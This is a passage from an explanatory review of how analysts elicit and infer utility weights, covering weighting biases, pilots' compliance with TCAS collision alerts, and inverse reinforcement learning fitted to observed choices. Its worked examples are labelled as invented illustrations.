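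Rank-based weights produce this effect automatically. When staying on course ranks second of three objectives, the rank-order centroid gives it a weight of 0.28. If the modeller splits that objective into fuel and time, and these rank second and third of four, they get 0.27 and 0.15, or 0.42 together. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* includes this mechanism in a general explanation, which is that people's scores mostly express the order of the attributes and only partly how strongly they care about each, and that the analyst then rescales the scores to add up to one.

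Researchers drew stronger conclusions about individuals than some of the early evidence supported. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that average weights in a large group tend towards equality. If everyone answered at random, each of three objectives would average a third, and splitting one of them in two would raise its total weight to a half. The average would therefore shift even if no individual consistently overweighted detail. Pöyhönen's thesis reports a later experiment in which individuals' weights did change when the value tree's structure changed.

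Asking about groups of objectives first can produce the opposite error. In hierarchical weighting, an expert might weight the environment against the economy and then divide each group's weight among its objectives. People avoid giving a group a very high or very low weight, so each objective in a small group ends up with more weight than each objective in a large one. Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found signs of this pattern, which suggests that the biases also occur outside laboratory studies of students.

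### One person, several sets of weights

Pöyhönen also describes an internet experiment in which people weighted attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off questions and AHP. The methods produced different weights, which she attributes to the numbers people are led to use in each method. For example, someone could rank three objectives and move in steps of ten. With SMART they start at 10 and answer 10, 20 and 30, so the top objective gets half the weight. With swing weighting they start at 100 and answer 100, 90 and 80, so it gets only 37%.

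Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, studied these starting points with university students choosing a means of transport. They found that SMART and swing weighting, which start from opposite ends, differ in the strength of anchoring, the pull of the starting point on later answers. Their earlier study of 146 students, *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021), found that the tendency to give every attribute the same weight was weaker with AHP and the best-worst method than with SMART, swing weighting and point allocation.

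That result doesn't make AHP the better method for a modeller who wants exchange rates, because uneven weights can still be wrong. It is also unclear how far the tendency extends beyond experiments, since Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of it in their 61 real cases.

### Attempts at correction

Telling people about a bias has had mixed results. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system, described in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*. Marttunen and colleagues, reviewing this and other work, say that splitting still affected people's weights after researchers told them to avoid it. Pöyhönen was more hopeful after an experiment in which a better understanding of the method reduced the biases. She recommends combining several methods and letting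 people see and revise the results as they go.

Analysts can also try to correct the weights afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) assumes that people start from equal weights within each group and then adjust too little towards their real view. Employees of an electric utility gave one set of weights with a hierarchy and one without. The paper used both sets to estimate how far each person's weights were biased towards equality, and the results were consistent with the assumption. The accuracy of the corrected weights depends on how well this assumption describes the way people answer.

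Trade-off questions have their own anchoring problem. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) tested it with 336 people choosing a flat. Monthly rent ranged from €600 to €1,500, the commute from 5 to 15 km and the distance to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. Rent mattered most to 85% of the participants.

One set of questions measured the other attributes against the most important one. For example, how far would the rent have to fall from €1,500 to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km? An answer of €1,140 covers 40% of the rent range, so if value changes linearly with rent, the commute has 40% of rent's weight. A person who starts at €1,500 and stops too early, at €1,230, would give the commute only 30%. The other set of questions had people improve the other attributes until they matched a full improvement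 in the least important one. Stopping too early there makes an attribute look more valuable, because a small improvement in it seems to be enough.

The average weights moved in the predicted directions:

| | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute as yardstick | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important attribute as yardstick | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
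| Both sets combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The average differences are modest, but for one person the weight of the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two sets. Sun and colleagues conclude that combining the questions, as in the best-worst tradeoff method, reduces the bias. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than for the bias itself. With three attributes, the combined method puts the weights of the top two between those from the separate sets, whatever people answer. Nobody knows these participants' true weights, so the combined weights could be further from them than the weights from one of the separate sets.

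An interviewer can still use the idea with pilots. Suppose a pilot would accept a change of 25 feet per second to increase the separation from 300 feet to 600. If the interviewer raises the change from zero, the pilot might stop at 20, which makes α1/α2 29 feet per second. If the interviewer fixes the change at 25 and raises the separation from 300 feet, the pilot might stop at 550, which makes the ratio 41. The true value is 36, between the two estimates, and the gap between them gives the modeller a rough idea of the error.

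An analyst's suggested starting point can also change the value curve elicited for a single attribute. Sun et al. (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, found this effect when they asked 320 people for the level that lies halfway in value between two others. The effect was smaller when the analyst added an opposite starting point or gave none. A modeller can use the same question to check whether a pilot's value function is logarithmic, but should avoid suggesting a distance. For separations of 100 and 2,000 feet, a pilot with a logarithmic value function should say 447 feet, and one with a linear one should say 1,050.

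Huang and Brunelli study criteria arranged in a hierarchy. They argue that experts find it hard to compare abstractions such as the environment and the economy, and that a small change in such a comparison alters the weights of all the criteria below. In their method, the expert compares concrete criteria within each group and then compares a few of them, typically the most and least important, across groups. A single calculation then finds all the weights. They apply the method to two published cases, which show that the calculation works but not that it brings the weights closer to what experts want.

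### Speaking for someone else

Sometimes the person whose choices matter won't answer questions. Heather Rosoff and Richard John proposed asking specialists on terrorism to answer as a terrorist leader would, a method they called decision analysis by proxy. Johannes Siebert, Detlof von Winterfeldt and John later drew on experts to identify the objectives of Islamic State and its followers. The interviews with pilots may also have been partly by proxy, since a pilot who explains what pilots do is partly speaking for colleagues.

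All the distortions described so far can affect a proxy's answers, and the proxy may also be wrong about the other person. Thurston and Tian found a mild form of this problem in their program for choosing bumper materials. Its original rules were partly based on interviews with bumper engineers and included their assumptions about what a typical truck designer wants. For a designer who minded risk less, the bumper chosen by those rules had a utility of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the one chosen using the designer's own utility function. A specialist on a terrorist group may likewise describe its typical member and miss a leader who takes unusual risks.

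*Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) adds that experts who estimate the consequences of a decision may have a stake in the outcome. The same could be true of proxies. An analyst who has spent years warning about one kind of attack may be inclined to assign the attackers a strong preference for it.

A proxy's uncertainty about someone else's weights differs from a person's uncertainty about their own. A pilot who can't decide between 20 and 30 feet per second may have no settled preference. An analyst who can't decide how much a terrorist leader values publicity is unsure about a fact, and could assign a probability to each possible weight.

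### Disagreement and ranges of weights

Averaging the weights, the simplest response to disagreement between experts, can give a poor forecast. Suppose one expert estimates pilots' α1/α2 at 12 feet per second and another at 36. If we ignore the RA, a pilot will change vertical speed by 15 feet per second to double the separation when α1/α2 is above 15/log 2, or about 22. The average of 24 implies that every pilot makes the change, but if each expert is right about half of the pilots, only half make it. A modeller who thinks pilots really differ should predict with each set of weights and average the predictions.

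Alternatively, the modeller can accept a range for each weight. Riabacke and colleagues describe methods in which the expert gives upper and lower limits. They note that these methods suit groups, because a range can cover everyone's answers. Members can then try to narrow the range by compromise.

In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman used ranges to decide how to respond to marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning and turned up in Sweden in 2012. An expert with more than 30 years of experience judged six responses by their effect on other wildlife, how long the effects would last, feasibility and cost. The researchers thought the extreme combinations in ordinary swing weighting would be hard to judge, so they let him choose moderate levels and asked about lotteries between them.

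His answers only had to place his point of indifference within a range. In one question, he preferred a guaranteed outcome with more harm to wildlife over a gamble with a 60% chance of a much less feasible project, but he preferred the gamble when that chance was 35%. The loss from the harm to wildlife was therefore between 35% and 60% of the loss from the drop in feasibility. For a two-level worsening in cost, the range was only 4% to 10%.

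The researchers calculated the expected utility of each response for all the weights that fitted these answers, and for a wide range of beliefs about whether any crayfish were left. They ruled out a response if its highest possible expected utility was below another's lowest. This eliminated draining the water combined with either adding a biocide or raising the pH. When they repeated the comparison separately for each extreme combination of beliefs about the crayfish's presence and the chance of detecting it, they also eliminated draining combined with dredging. That left doing nothing, fishing the crayfish out, and draining the water and removing them by hand. Fishing had the best worst case. The managers had done nothing, and nobody had found another marmorkrebs in Sweden by the time of the study.

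An adviser can stop there and leave the choice to the client, but a forecaster has to predict what the person will do. The invented answers in this section give values of α1/α2 from 18 to 36 feet per second, depending on the method. In the earlier false-alarm example, with α2 = 1 and α3 = 0.5, a pilot with α1 = 18 climbs if they think the chance of a real threat is above 43%, and one with α1 = 36 climbs if they think it is above 22%. A modeller who accepts the whole range can predict that pilots who put the chance above 43% will climb and that those who put it below 22% will stay level. For pilots in between, the prediction depends on which weight is right.

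## Whether stated priorities match behaviour

All the methods for drawing weights from experts assume that people know what drives their choices. If a pilot is wrong about that, better questions will only produce a more precise description of the pilot's mistaken belief. Researchers can test the assumption by having people make a long series of choices, finding the weights that best fit those choices, and comparing these inferred weights with the same people's stated weights.

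### What people know about their own weights

Early researchers doubted that people's stated priorities match their behaviour. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded in a 1971 review that people overestimate the weight they give to minor considerations and underestimate how heavily they rely on a few major ones. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and instead explain those choices with plausible theories. In one demonstration, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nobody gave its position as a reason.

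Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that early studies of weights assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, which many people don't. In three of their five studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. Within each person, the correlation between stated weights and those inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

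About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. When everyone who relied on a single attribute is excluded, the average correlations are still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

In the other two studies, observers looked at somebody else's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights accurately. Their guesses correlated with the inferred weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the figures for the people who had made the choices. So the choosers seem to have known something about themselves that the observers did not learn from their choices. Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, though they can't rule out that people were applying theories about their own character. A pilot who explains what pilots in general do is more like one of the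 observers.

The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. None predicted more than 0.80.

Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee correct trade-off rates. Suppose a person's inferred weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and they report 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. The correlation is almost exactly 1, because the reported weights follow the same pattern but are closer together. But the person's choices imply that the top attribute matters six times as much as the bottom one, while the reported weights imply about twice as much. This difference matters to a modeller who needs an accurate ratio α1/α2 for a pilot.

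### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools described by seven attributes, such as the graduation rate and the average rating from parents. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights and those inferred from the choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

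One of the studies included only parents of high-school-aged children, who might be expected to have thought about the question. The correlation between their stated and inferred weights was 0.54, about the same as in a mixed sample. Using the stated weights instead of the inferred ones changed the predicted school in 16% of 2,828 choices, compared with up to 21% in the other studies.

These percentages compare two sets of predictions with each other, not with the school the person picked, so they don't show that stated weights predicted the other 84% of choices correctly. The 16% also partly reflects estimation error rather than poor self-knowledge, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights. To measure how much this error lowers the correlations, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. In the study of parents, the simulated correlation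 was only 0.77, and the real parents' correlation was about 70% of that.

The way the two teams calculated their correlations may explain much of the remaining difference. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and asked whether the attributes with high stated weights also had high inferred weights. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and asked whether the people who stated a high weight for it also had a high inferred weight. Three invented parents show how far apart the answers can be:

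| | Inferred: graduation, tests, advanced courses | Stated: graduation, tests, advanced courses |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 25, 15 |
| Parent B | 55, 30, 15 | 55, 30, 15 |
| Parent C | 60, 25, 15 | 50, 30, 20 |

Each parent's stated and inferred weights correlate at 0.99 or more, because all three know that graduation matters most to them. But across parents, the stated and inferred weights for graduation correlate at −1, since the parent who claims to care most about it has the lowest inferred weight. People could know their own priorities fairly well and still have little idea how those priorities differ from other people's.

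This second gap in knowledge is acceptable if the modeller wants one utility function for all pilots, but it matters more if the model has to predict which pilots will ignore an alarm.

Other differences between the studies probably helped Morris's participants. They made seven times as many choices, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Their weights could be negative, so people gained some accuracy just by knowing that traffic counts against a home. The researchers also identified how each person chose, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer fitted a weighted sum to everyone's choices.

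Both studies gave people a complete list of attributes. In an open interview, people must also think of the attributes themselves, and the shoppers with the stockings never thought of position. The interviewed pilots' three priorities could therefore be in roughly the right order but leave out something that affects what pilots do.

### Choosing without weighing everything

Many people do not add up all the attributes when they choose, as a weighted sum assumes. Morris and colleagues found that a full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants. The others simplified by relying on one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Participants reported these shortcuts less accurately than their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination they had used, compared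 with 17% expected by chance.

In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) looked for shortcuts in political choices. Each participant made 30 choices between immigrants to admit to the United States, 30 between Senate candidates and 30 between climate policies. When the two options differed on every attribute, a statistical model classed 68% of people as using shortcuts and 30% as using a weighted sum. When some attributes could be equal, the figures were 58% and 40%. The most common shortcut was to choose the option that was better on the most important attribute, and to consider the next attribute only if the options tied.

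Between 67% and 76% of people changed their most likely strategy at least once across the three subjects, so a modeller can't assume that someone who weighs everything when choosing a candidate will do so in other decisions.

A weighted sum can still predict some of these people's choices. Each attribute in Banavar and Bansak's experiments had only two levels. With three such attributes weighted 4, 2 and 1, the top attribute outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third, so a person who adds up the weights makes the same choices as one who goes down the list and stops at the first difference.

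A finite weight cannot represent a strict priority when the attributes vary continuously, as they do for pilots. A pilot who always puts separation first would accept any change of course to gain one more foot, and no finite α1 can produce that behaviour at every distance. The pilots who told Lee and Wolpert that they would do whatever is necessary to avoid a collision may have been describing a rule of this kind, probably with a distance beyond which they stop worrying. The pilot formula represents that rule as a trade-off between separation and change of course.

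### What pilots remember and what radar records

Nobody has interviewed a group of pilots to get their utility weights and then observed how the same pilots respond to real alarms. The nearest evidence is a comparison of pilots' reports of their own responses with radar records of other pilots' responses.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, ran a voluntary online survey that 3,800 pilots answered, and reported the results in *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Of the 1,321 pilots who had received an RA in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 194 (15%) had at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. Because some had received several RAs, EUROCONTROL also estimated the share of RAs not followed. The pilots recalled at least 2,048 RAs and had not followed about 229 of them (11%).

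The most common reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. Another 15% of the RAs had ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. Lack of trust in TCAS accounted for fewer than 5% of the answers. According to *TCAS RA Survey* (2022), a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, pilots may have had a legitimate reason for not following about 38% of the unfollowed RAs. The summary does not count seeing the other aircraft as a legitimate reason, although the FAA allows pilots to rely on a definite sighting if they can keep clear.

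The radar evidence looks much worse. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, recorded over 12 months in the busiest part of European airspace. They judged the pilots' responses by two methods. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react, then checks whether the vertical speed is changing as fast as it should.

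| Type of RA | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 30% |
| Descend | 25% | 34% |
| Stop descending and level off | 42% | 69% |
| Stop climbing and level off | 44% | 62% |
| All assessed | 38% | 55% |

Method A is harsh on pilots who have to reverse direction. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb at the same rate. Even if the crew responds exactly as TCAS assumes, after eight seconds the vertical speed has changed by only about 1,450 feet per minute, so the aircraft is still descending slightly.

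Partly for this reason, 34% of responses count as going in the opposite direction under Method A, but only 1% under Method B. The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, warned in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of pilots had manoeuvred the wrong way, but many of those pilots had not finished reversing direction.

The survey's 11% and the radar study's failure rate of 45% or 62% measure different things. A pilot who climbed too gently may sincerely remember following the RA, but the radar study counts that response as a failure. Under Method B, 31% of responses were too weak and 4% were excessive. In only about 10% of responses did the pilot do nothing or move the wrong way, and this is the figure most comparable to the survey's 11%.

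The close match is partly coincidence. Climb and descend RAs made up about half of the RAs that surveyed pilots described following, but only 23% of those in the radar data, where instructions to level off were far more common. Pilots did nothing or moved the wrong way after about 27% of climb and descend RAs, but after very few of the others. If the radar data had contained the same mix of RAs as the survey, the 10% would have been higher.

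The survey's results also depended on who chose to answer and what they were willing to admit. More than a quarter of the pilots who reported an unfollowed RA declined to say how many, and EUROCONTROL assumed they were like the rest. It acknowledges that many respondents were reporting a breach of regulations or company rules.

### 80,955 encounters in the United States

The largest of the three studies is *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (2018), by Londner and Moss of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. From radar recordings made between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large American airports, they selected 80,955 encounters in which the first RA was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although these RAs call for 1,500 feet per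 minute.

| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Climb RA | 64% | 44% |
| Descend RA | 37% | 77% |
| RA opposed the current vertical motion | 35% | 29% |
| The same, but not on a parallel approach | 20% | 47% |
| The same, on a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |

On a parallel approach, two aircraft descend side by side towards neighbouring runways. TCAS often sounds an unnecessary alarm, and a pilot who obeys an instruction to climb has to abandon the landing. Many pilots can see the other aircraft and expect it to be there.

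The 56% is higher than the European figures for climb and descend RAs, but the American test is much easier to pass, and some of the pilots counted as compliant simply stayed on course. An aircraft on approach that is already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute meets the 400-foot threshold for a descend RA even if the crew does nothing. In one group of such aircraft, which made up 5% of the data, compliance was 99.98%.

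Compliance was lower when the other aircraft was closer. Among pilots who were nearly level, were not on a parallel approach and received a climb RA, 70% complied if the other aircraft was 2 to 3 nautical miles away at the time of the alarm. Compliance was 57% at 1 to 2 miles and 39% at less than a mile.

Londner and Moss turned these patterns into predictions with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others and a table of probabilities for each variable. They considered variables such as altitude, airspace and aircraft type. In the network they selected, the probability of compliance depended on five variables: whether the RA opposed the current motion, whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach, whether the instruction was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance and the current vertical speed. The table for compliance gives a probability for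 every combination of these five.

Londner and Moss measured the error as the difference between this probability and what the pilot did, scored as 1 for complying and 0 for not. The root mean square error was 0.39. A model that predicts 56% for everyone has an error of √(0.56 × 0.44), or about 0.50, so the table cuts the average squared error by about 38%. They calculated both errors on the encounters they had used to build the table, which favours the table somewhat, though less than it would in a small dataset.

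They then put the table into a simulation of nearly four million encounters, many of them on course for a near-collision. They ran the simulation again with every pilot complying 66% of the time, the table's average for these encounters. They measured risk as the chance of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. This ratio was 21% higher with the table than with the constant rate when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. The average compliance was the same, but the table assigned lower compliance to the encounters in which a response would have helped most.

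### Staying on course, obeying and avoiding collision

The American data support the pilots' claim that they want to stay on course. Compliance was 29% when the RA opposed the aircraft's vertical motion, which implies about 71% when it did not. The pilot formula predicts a difference in this direction, because the penalty α2|ż − a| grows with the change in vertical speed.

However, vertical speed may be the wrong measure of that wish. When the RA opposed the aircraft's current motion, pilots complied 47% of the time outside parallel approaches and only 7% of the time on them. The model deducts the same number of points for reversing a descent of 750 feet per minute in both cases, but a real pilot who does this on approach also gives up the landing. That loss is much the same at any climb rate, so a modeller might represent it with a fixed penalty for abandoning the approach.

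Michalski and Drozdowski's data support the same conclusion. Under Method B, 13 of 53 descending pilots followed a climb RA correctly, compared with 2 of 22 in level flight, although the pilots in level flight needed a smaller change in vertical speed. The numbers are small, and some of the descending aircraft may have been about to level off anyway. But an aircraft in level flight is often at an altitude assigned by a controller, and its pilot may be more reluctant to leave that altitude than to change a descent that has to end soon.

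Evidence for the wish to obey TCAS is harder to find, because an RA is both an order and information. The 70% of nearly level pilots who climbed when the other aircraft was 2 to 3 miles away may have been obeying, or may have believed that climbing was safer. Londner and Moss also report that the pilots who complied reached an average maximum vertical speed close to the 1,500 feet per minute that the RA requires. The term α3|T − a| could produce this by rewarding the pilot for matching the RA exactly. But the average could also be close to 1,500 if some pilots climbed much faster than instructed and others much more slowly.

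In the survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an RA was that they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who can see it feels less uncertain, so this fits the idea that pilots defer to TCAS more when they are uncertain. A constant α3 can't represent deference that varies with uncertainty.

Avoiding collision seems to be the priority that conflicts most with the data. If fear grows as the other aircraft gets closer, compliance should presumably be highest at short range, but it was lowest. This comparison is misleading partly because the formula uses the minimum separation over the whole encounter, while Londner and Moss measured the distance at the time of the alarm. TCAS times its alarms relative to the closest approach, so an alarm at short range usually means the aircraft are closing slowly, and the pilot may have as much time as in a faster encounter at longer range.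 Londner and Moss suggest that these encounters also tend to happen at lower altitudes, where pilots are more likely to see each other.

Some pilots who did not follow an RA came close to another aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski compared vertical distances in encounters where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile of each other horizontally. After descend RAs, the average was 407 feet for four pilots who complied and 60 feet for two who were climbing. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that pilots sometimes ignore RAs even when it isn't safe to do so.

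### Wrong weights or a wrong picture

A pilot who ignores a real threat may care too little about separation or may have misjudged the situation. An incident in EUROCONTROL's report is a clear case of misjudgement. The crew of a BAe 125 business jet were descending to land when TCAS told them to climb. They had seen the other aircraft, a small Cessna, and kept descending, but they had not noticed that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Climbing as instructed would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

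The pilot formula can reproduce this behaviour with any reasonable weights, as long as the model gives the crew the wrong belief. In the earlier false-alarm example, where climbing increases the separation from 100 feet to 500 if the threat is real, a pilot who gives a real threat the probability p climbs when

p α1 log(501/101) > 25(α2 − α3)

The left side contains the product of p, the pilot's belief in the threat, and α1, their concern about separation, so halving either has the same effect. Radar records whether the pilot climbed but not p, so a modeller can't tell from it which of the two was low.

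Suppose a pilot with α1 = 30, α2 = 1 and α3 = 0.5 sees the other aircraft, puts the chance of a real threat at 10% and stays level. A modeller who doesn't know about the sighting assumes that the pilot put the chance at 50%, and concludes that α1 must be below about 16. If the same pilot is later in cloud, can't see the other aircraft and puts the chance at 40%, they will climb, because their threshold is 26%. A model with α1 = 15 has a threshold of 52%, so it wrongly predicts that they will stay level.

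Londner and Moss's simulation may contain a similar error. Their radar data do not include sightings or radio calls with controllers. In the simulated encounters where a response would help most, the aircraft are typically level and heading straight for each other. The table's low compliance for such cases comes partly from real encounters in which the pilots probably saw the other aircraft and could safely ignore the alarm. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch. Real pilots might comply more often if a collision were coming, in which case the 21% increase in risk would be too large.

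Lee and Wolpert's model doesn't include sightings either. Its pilots see the other aircraft's position with the same average error at any range. If the errors shrank at short range in good visibility, the model might reproduce the low compliance there without any change to its weights. An experimenter could test this by putting pilots through the same simulated encounters with the other aircraft sometimes visible and sometimes hidden by cloud. A large difference in compliance would support changing how the model represents what pilots see.

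Sightings probably don't explain all non-compliance. If they did, compliance should improve at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and pilots are less likely to spot each other in time. Michalski and Drozdowski found no such improvement. Above 29,000 feet, pilots correctly followed only 14% of climb RAs and 17% of descend RAs by Method A, which the researchers note contradicts the usual belief about sightings. The survey does fit the sighting explanation, since 46% of the unfollowed RAs happened below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those followed.

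The survey and the radar study may reflect different kinds of failure. Pilots are likely to remember deciding to ignore an RA because they could see the other aircraft, but may never learn that they responded too slowly or too gently. Under the formula, a gentle response can be a deliberate compromise. In the head-on encounter described earlier, a pilot with α1 = 10, α2 = 1 and α3 = 0.5 does best to climb at 20 feet per second instead of the 25 that the RA calls for. But a pilot may also climb too gently because they are startled or out of practice, and fitting weights to that response would treat a mistake as a preference.

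## Learning a utility function from choices

A modeller who doubts what pilots say about their priorities can use their choices instead. The modeller writes a utility function with unknown weights, calculates the probability it gives each observed choice, and searches for the weights that make the whole set of choices most probable.

### Fitting weights to single choices

Suppose one pilot flies 60 encounters in a simulator. No RA has sounded yet, so α3 plays no part. In each encounter the pilot can hold course or make one particular change of vertical speed, and knows what separation each option will give. The results are invented:

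| Separation if the pilot holds course | Separation if the pilot changes course | Change of vertical speed | Encounters | Times the pilot changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 600 feet | 15 ft/s | 20 | 14 |
| 300 feet | 600 feet | 25 ft/s | 20 | 8 |
| 300 feet | 1,200 feet | 40 ft/s | 20 | 12 |

Let d be the separation from holding course, d′ the separation from changing it, and x the size of the change. Ignoring the offset, the logit rule gives

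P(change) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1 log(d′/d) − w2 x)))

where w1 = λα1 and w2 = λα2. The likelihood is the product of the 60 probabilities that the model assigns to what the pilot actually did. Modellers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If both weights are zero, every choice has a probability of one half and the log-likelihood is −41.6. The highest value that any weights can reach is −39.1, at w1 = 3.9 and w2 = 0.125.

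A computer finds these weights by adjusting them in small steps until the likelihood stops rising. At that point, the model's expected totals equal the pilot's, which over 34 manoeuvres were 46 doublings of separation (a quadrupling counts as two) and 890 feet per second of course changes.

The estimated trade-off rate α1/α2 is 3.9/0.125, or about 31 feet per second, with a standard error of about 2.5. Each weight has a standard error of about half its size. Sixty choices are therefore enough to estimate where this pilot switches from holding course to changing it, but they give only a rough idea of how sharply the pilot switches.

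The same calculation works when people only compare options in pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of pairwise preferences is a logit model with two options, and that researchers fit it by maximising the same likelihood.

### Learning from sequences of actions

Real pilots can act more than once. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, and the pilot will know in five seconds whether it is. Climbing now carries a penalty of 12 points. If the pilot waits and the alarm is real, a steeper climb gives the same separation with a penalty of 25 points. The average penalty for waiting is therefore 5 points, so even a pilot who would climb for any real threat should wait. A modeller who treats waiting as a decision to hold course throughout would wrongly conclude that the pilot cares little about separation.

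Reinforcement learning methods start from a reward, the utility a person receives at each step, and find good behaviour when each action affects later options. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to work out how pilots would behave under a reward with six weighted terms, including the number of aircraft nearby, progress towards the destination and effort. Albaba and Yildiz (2019) review this line of work, which grew out of Lee and Wolpert's model, in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward from behaviour.

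The most common version uses the principle of maximum entropy, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues) applied to this problem. Many patterns of behaviour could produce the same average totals for quantities such as separation and course changes. The method picks the most random of these patterns, so that it assumes nothing about the person beyond those totals.

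The modeller describes each situation as a state s, each possible move as an action a, and the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features, r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a). They also need p(s′|s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a discount factor β that shrinks later rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows when λ is set to 1:

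1. The modeller guesses the weights θ.
2. Working backwards from the end, the modeller calculates the value of each action, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′), and of each state, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).
3. These values give the probability of each action, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the logit rule with future rewards included.
4. Working forwards from the recorded starting points, the modeller calculates the average total of each feature that these probabilities would produce.
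5. The modeller raises a feature's weight if people accumulated more of it than the model predicts, lowers the weight if they accumulated less, and returns to step 2 until the totals match.

The original version counted randomness in the environment as well as in the person's choices, which biased it towards risky behaviour. These steps belong to a 2010 version, which counts only the randomness in the choices.

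Matching the totals in this way is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. Economists had reached nearly the same equations in the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, but they attribute the apparent randomness to circumstances that the person can see and the researcher can't.

Early applications were in driving. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) learned the route preferences of more than 25 taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of journeys. In aviation, *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) used aircraft tracks from an FAA data feed to learn a cost function that imitates arrival routes and separation rules. The function describes how controllers organise traffic, so its weights can't be used to model a pilot in an emergency.

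### Two studies of drivers

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimated weights from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 in California. They cut each driver's passage into 50 five-second pieces, fitted the weights to 35 of them and tested them on the other 15. For each piece, they generated about 30 paths the driver could have taken by combining a range of target speeds with the current and neighbouring lanes.

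The reward had eight features: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerkiness, the risk from the cars in front and behind, the braking forced on other drivers, and collision. The risk from the car in front was exp(−h), where h is the time in seconds the driver would take to reach that car's current position. With a negative weight, this term is the exponential curve described earlier, applied to time instead of distance.

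Most drivers had high weights on the two risks, while the weights on speed, comfort and consideration for others varied. On the fitted pieces, the model assigned a typical probability of about 13% to the path the driver took, compared with about 3% for a random guess. On the test pieces, the best of its three most probable paths ended on average 2.07 metres from the driver's real position. With one set of weights for all drivers, the error was 2.68 metres.

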